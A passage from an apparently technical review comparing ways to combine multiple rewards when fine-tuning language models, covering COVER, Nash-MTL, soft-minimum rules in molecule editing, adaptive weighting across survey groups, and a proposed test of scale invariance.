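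COVER uses a weighted sum and raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the update falls below a target. With a high target for accuracy, the weight on accuracy grew from 33% to 74% of the total. Final accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, averaged over three runs, and conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER depends on the scale of the rewards because the target is a fixed number. Scaling up a reward raises its covariance, which can bring it up to the target and stop COVER from raising that reward's weight.

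In the single-run comparison of all the methods, COVER's accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model fell by 4 points from its peak, while the plain sum's fell by 14. In a shorter experiment averaged over three runs, COVER's fell by 15.7 points and the plain sum's by 14.1. Differences of 10 points between methods in the single-run comparison may therefore not be reliable.

### Nash-MTL against the plain sum

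On the mathematics problems, interference lowered the plain sum's accuracy by 20 points on Qwen3-1.7B. Nash-MTL and all the other methods avoided interference there, although PAMA did so by failing to learn, so the result doesn't show a particular benefit from bargaining. On both Qwen2.5 models, Nash-MTL's accuracy fell by at least 10 points.

The guarantee that each Nash-MTL update raises every score requires exact gradients and small steps. Lu and Jiang had to estimate the gradients from batches of 32 prompts and approximate the weights, so scores could still fall. They also found little conflict between the rewards' gradients, which became nearly perpendicular during training, so Nash-MTL could do little more than equalize their lengths.

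The next table gives some IFEval results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs. The weights in the last row are for length, instructions and conciseness, in that order.

| Method | Length | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| Fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

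Nash-MTL scored lower than the plain sum on two rewards and higher on one. Its length score had a standard deviation of 0.307 across the three runs, so the difference of 0.087 on that reward is little evidence that either method does better on length.

The three scores in the last row, which uses unequal weights, add up to 2.56, while training on the plain sum reached 2.31. Part of the gap may come from conciseness, which is measured in each run against that run's own earlier responses, but the other two scores also have a higher total with the unequal weights. If training had found the best policy for the plain sum, no other weights could have produced a higher total. The table therefore reflects how well training worked under each method as much as what each method was designed to maximize.

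Smooth Tchebycheff ended with one-token responses, although it is supposed to favour whichever reward is doing worst. This is probably because once every sampled response is one token long, they all get the same length score, so even a very large weight on length has no effect. The same could happen to any rule that works by changing weights. COVER, for example, kept raising the weight on coverage, but news summaries still shrank to about four tokens.

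### A product and a soft minimum in molecule design

In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between rules. They trained language models to edit drug-like molecules written as text. Each task involves three to five properties, and an edit succeeds if it improves every deficient property by a set margin and keeps each of the others within its margin. The margin is 1 for one property and 0.1 or 0.2 for the rest, so the properties are on very different scales.

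Their ablation compared an average with a geometric mean under GRPO, and a sum with a soft minimum under GDPO. The soft minimum is the log-sum-exp rule with α = −1, applied to each response's standardized scores. "Aligned" scores first go through a sigmoid that equals 0.5 at a property's target. The sigmoid's steepness is inversely proportional to that property's margin. The next table gives results for a model based on Mistral-7B. Similarity measures how much of the original molecule's structure remains.

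| Training | Success rate (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7 | 0.58 |
| GRPO, average | 24.2 | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7 | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of aligned scores | 48.9 | 0.59 |
| GDPO, sum | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3 | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum of aligned scores | 47.0 | 0.59 |

The GRPO rows do not separate the effect of the rule from that of the units. The average may have done badly because one property had larger numbers, and there is no row for an average of aligned scores. Alignment also helped the geometric mean, which needs no correction for units. Besides changing units, though, the sigmoid makes every score positive, moves the zero point and flattens the reward once a property is well past its target. Gao and colleagues do not specify which scores the geometric mean used before alignment.

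The GDPO rows are more informative about the rule because GDPO standardizes first, so both the sum and the soft minimum start from scores without units. Differences in units therefore can't explain the gap between 9.5% and 37.3%. The soft minimum may do better because it gives most weight to the weakest property, and success requires every property to pass. But this doesn't explain why training on the sum left the model far worse than it started. Noise may have contributed, since each standard deviation came from only four sampled molecules.

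Gao and colleagues argue that, because of the shape of the trade-off between properties, an average favours molecules that are excellent on one property and poor on another. This is true if balanced molecules lie below the straight line between two such extremes. If they lie above it, some weighted average will score a balanced molecule highest.

When the scores were aligned, the product and the soft minimum performed similarly. The geometric mean with GRPO did slightly better on Mistral, and the soft minimum with GDPO did better on a Llama model (43.4% against 40.3%). Standardizing also makes the soft minimum scale-invariant.

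### Averages, minimums and adaptive weights across groups

Each reward in *APPA* represents a group of people rather than an objective. *APPA* trained three small models to predict how different groups answer survey questions, either by giving the share of people who choose each option or by ranking the options. Each group's reward measures how close the prediction is to that group's estimated answers, with 1 for a perfect match, so the rewards share a unit and a zero point.

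The average and minimum rules combine the groups' rewards for each response. The adaptive rule computes a weight α_g for each group that is larger when the group's recent scores are lower, and trains on

log((e^(α_1 r_1) + … + e^(α_n r_n)) / n).

It switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. The next table gives results for an international survey in which each group is a country. Each cell shows the average score across countries, then the score of the worst-off country.

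| Task and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
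| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

The minimum rule helped the worst-off country in all three ranking tests, but for predicting shares it matched the average on two of the three models. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the minimum rule works on each response separately, so it targets the country that response serves worst, which may not be the country that does worst overall.

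The adaptive rule had the highest average score in every row, beating even training on the average itself. As with the fixed weights on IFEval, this can't happen if training finds the best policy for each rule and that policy carries over to new questions. The adaptive rule may have provided a better training signal. Its advantage was less consistent on a survey of American demographic groups, where the minimum rule gave the worst-off group a higher ranking score than the adaptive rule did on two of the three models.

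The adaptive formula does not itself favour equality. If two groups both have a weight of 0.5, a response with rewards of 1 and 0 scores 0.28, while one with rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25. The formula can protect a neglected group only through the weights, which respond to past scores. These weights also depend on the units, because the rule turns a fixed difference in past scores into a fixed ratio of weights.

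An earlier paper from the same team, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the average, minimum, maximum and an adaptive rule on one model. It reports that adaptive weights gave the fairest results with competitive overall scores. Two of the paper's reward formulas are distances, for which lower is better. With these formulas as written, the minimum rule would protect the best-served group instead of the worst-served one. *APPA* avoids this problem by subtracting a distance from 1 in the corresponding formulas.

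### Why seven rules gave the same result

In 2024, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* compared seven rules for combining scores on principles such as factuality, toxicity and empathy. The rules were a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, the median, a low quantile, an average with a penalty for disagreement, and the geometric mean. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from GPT-2-medium models trained with each rule. The differences between the rules were no larger than noise, but all seven beat a model trained on a single overall preference score.

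Overlap between the principles probably explains much of this result. The paper reports fairly strong correlations between some of them, but only weak ones between sycophancy and the rest. If all the scores rise and fall together, every rule that rewards higher scores ranks the responses in the same order.

Even moderate correlation between scores makes the rules hard to tell apart. The next table shows how closely the average and the minimum agree across responses for two normally distributed scores with the same mean and spread.

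| Correlation between the two scores | Correlation between their average and minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| −0.8 | 0.48 |

Rules can diverge more with twelve scores than with two, but the pattern suggests that a comparison needs rewards that conflict.

The scores probably also had similar units, because the preference models usually started from the same language model and each learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices between responses to the same prompts. The weighted sum used weights fitted to human preferences, which would correct for many differences in scale. Mismatched scales were therefore unlikely to distort a plain sum much.

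The test may also have been too coarse to distinguish the rules. The geometric mean did as well as the others despite its problem with negative scores, so either the problem rarely arose or the judge could not detect the damage in models as weak as GPT-2-medium. The result is evidence that the rule matters little when rewards agree and have similar scales, but it does not show that the same holds when rewards conflict.

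### A direct test of scale

These comparisons mostly change the rule without changing each reward's unit. A direct test of scale invariance would keep the rule fixed, multiply one reward model's scores by 0.1, 1 and 10, and train a new policy each time. The warehouse experiment similarly randomized the reward scales, but for a small planning problem.

A version for language models could compare a plain sum, GDPO, the max-min rule and the policy-level log-sum (with the reference policy as its baseline) on two groups with conflicting preferences. If the three-policy example is a good guide, enlarging B's scores should move the plain sum towards B and the max-min rule towards A, without changing the results of GDPO or the log-sum. The researcher should measure every result in the original units and have independent judges compare the responses.

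Three precautions would make the results easier to interpret. The researcher should first check that weights of 0.1 and 10 produce clearly different policies, because otherwise no rule could fail the test. Each condition needs several runs to separate the effect of rescaling from variation between runs. The policies should also have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, because enlarging one reward in a plain sum also weakens the KL penalty relative to the total.

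The test could also expose parts of the software that depend on units. For example, Lu and Jiang cap Nash-MTL's weights at 1,000. If a reward's gradient has length 1 and the researcher divides the reward's scores by 10,000, the reward needs a weight of about 10,000. The cap would rule out that weight and break the invariance.

Another version could change the scale as it changes in practice, by making one group's choices noisier and refitting its reward model. If 20% of the group's recorded choices are reversed at random, a fitted gap of 1 point shrinks to 0.57 and a gap of 3 points shrinks to 1.22. The larger gap shrinks proportionally more, so the noise doesn't just change the unit, and even a scale-invariant rule could choose a different policy.
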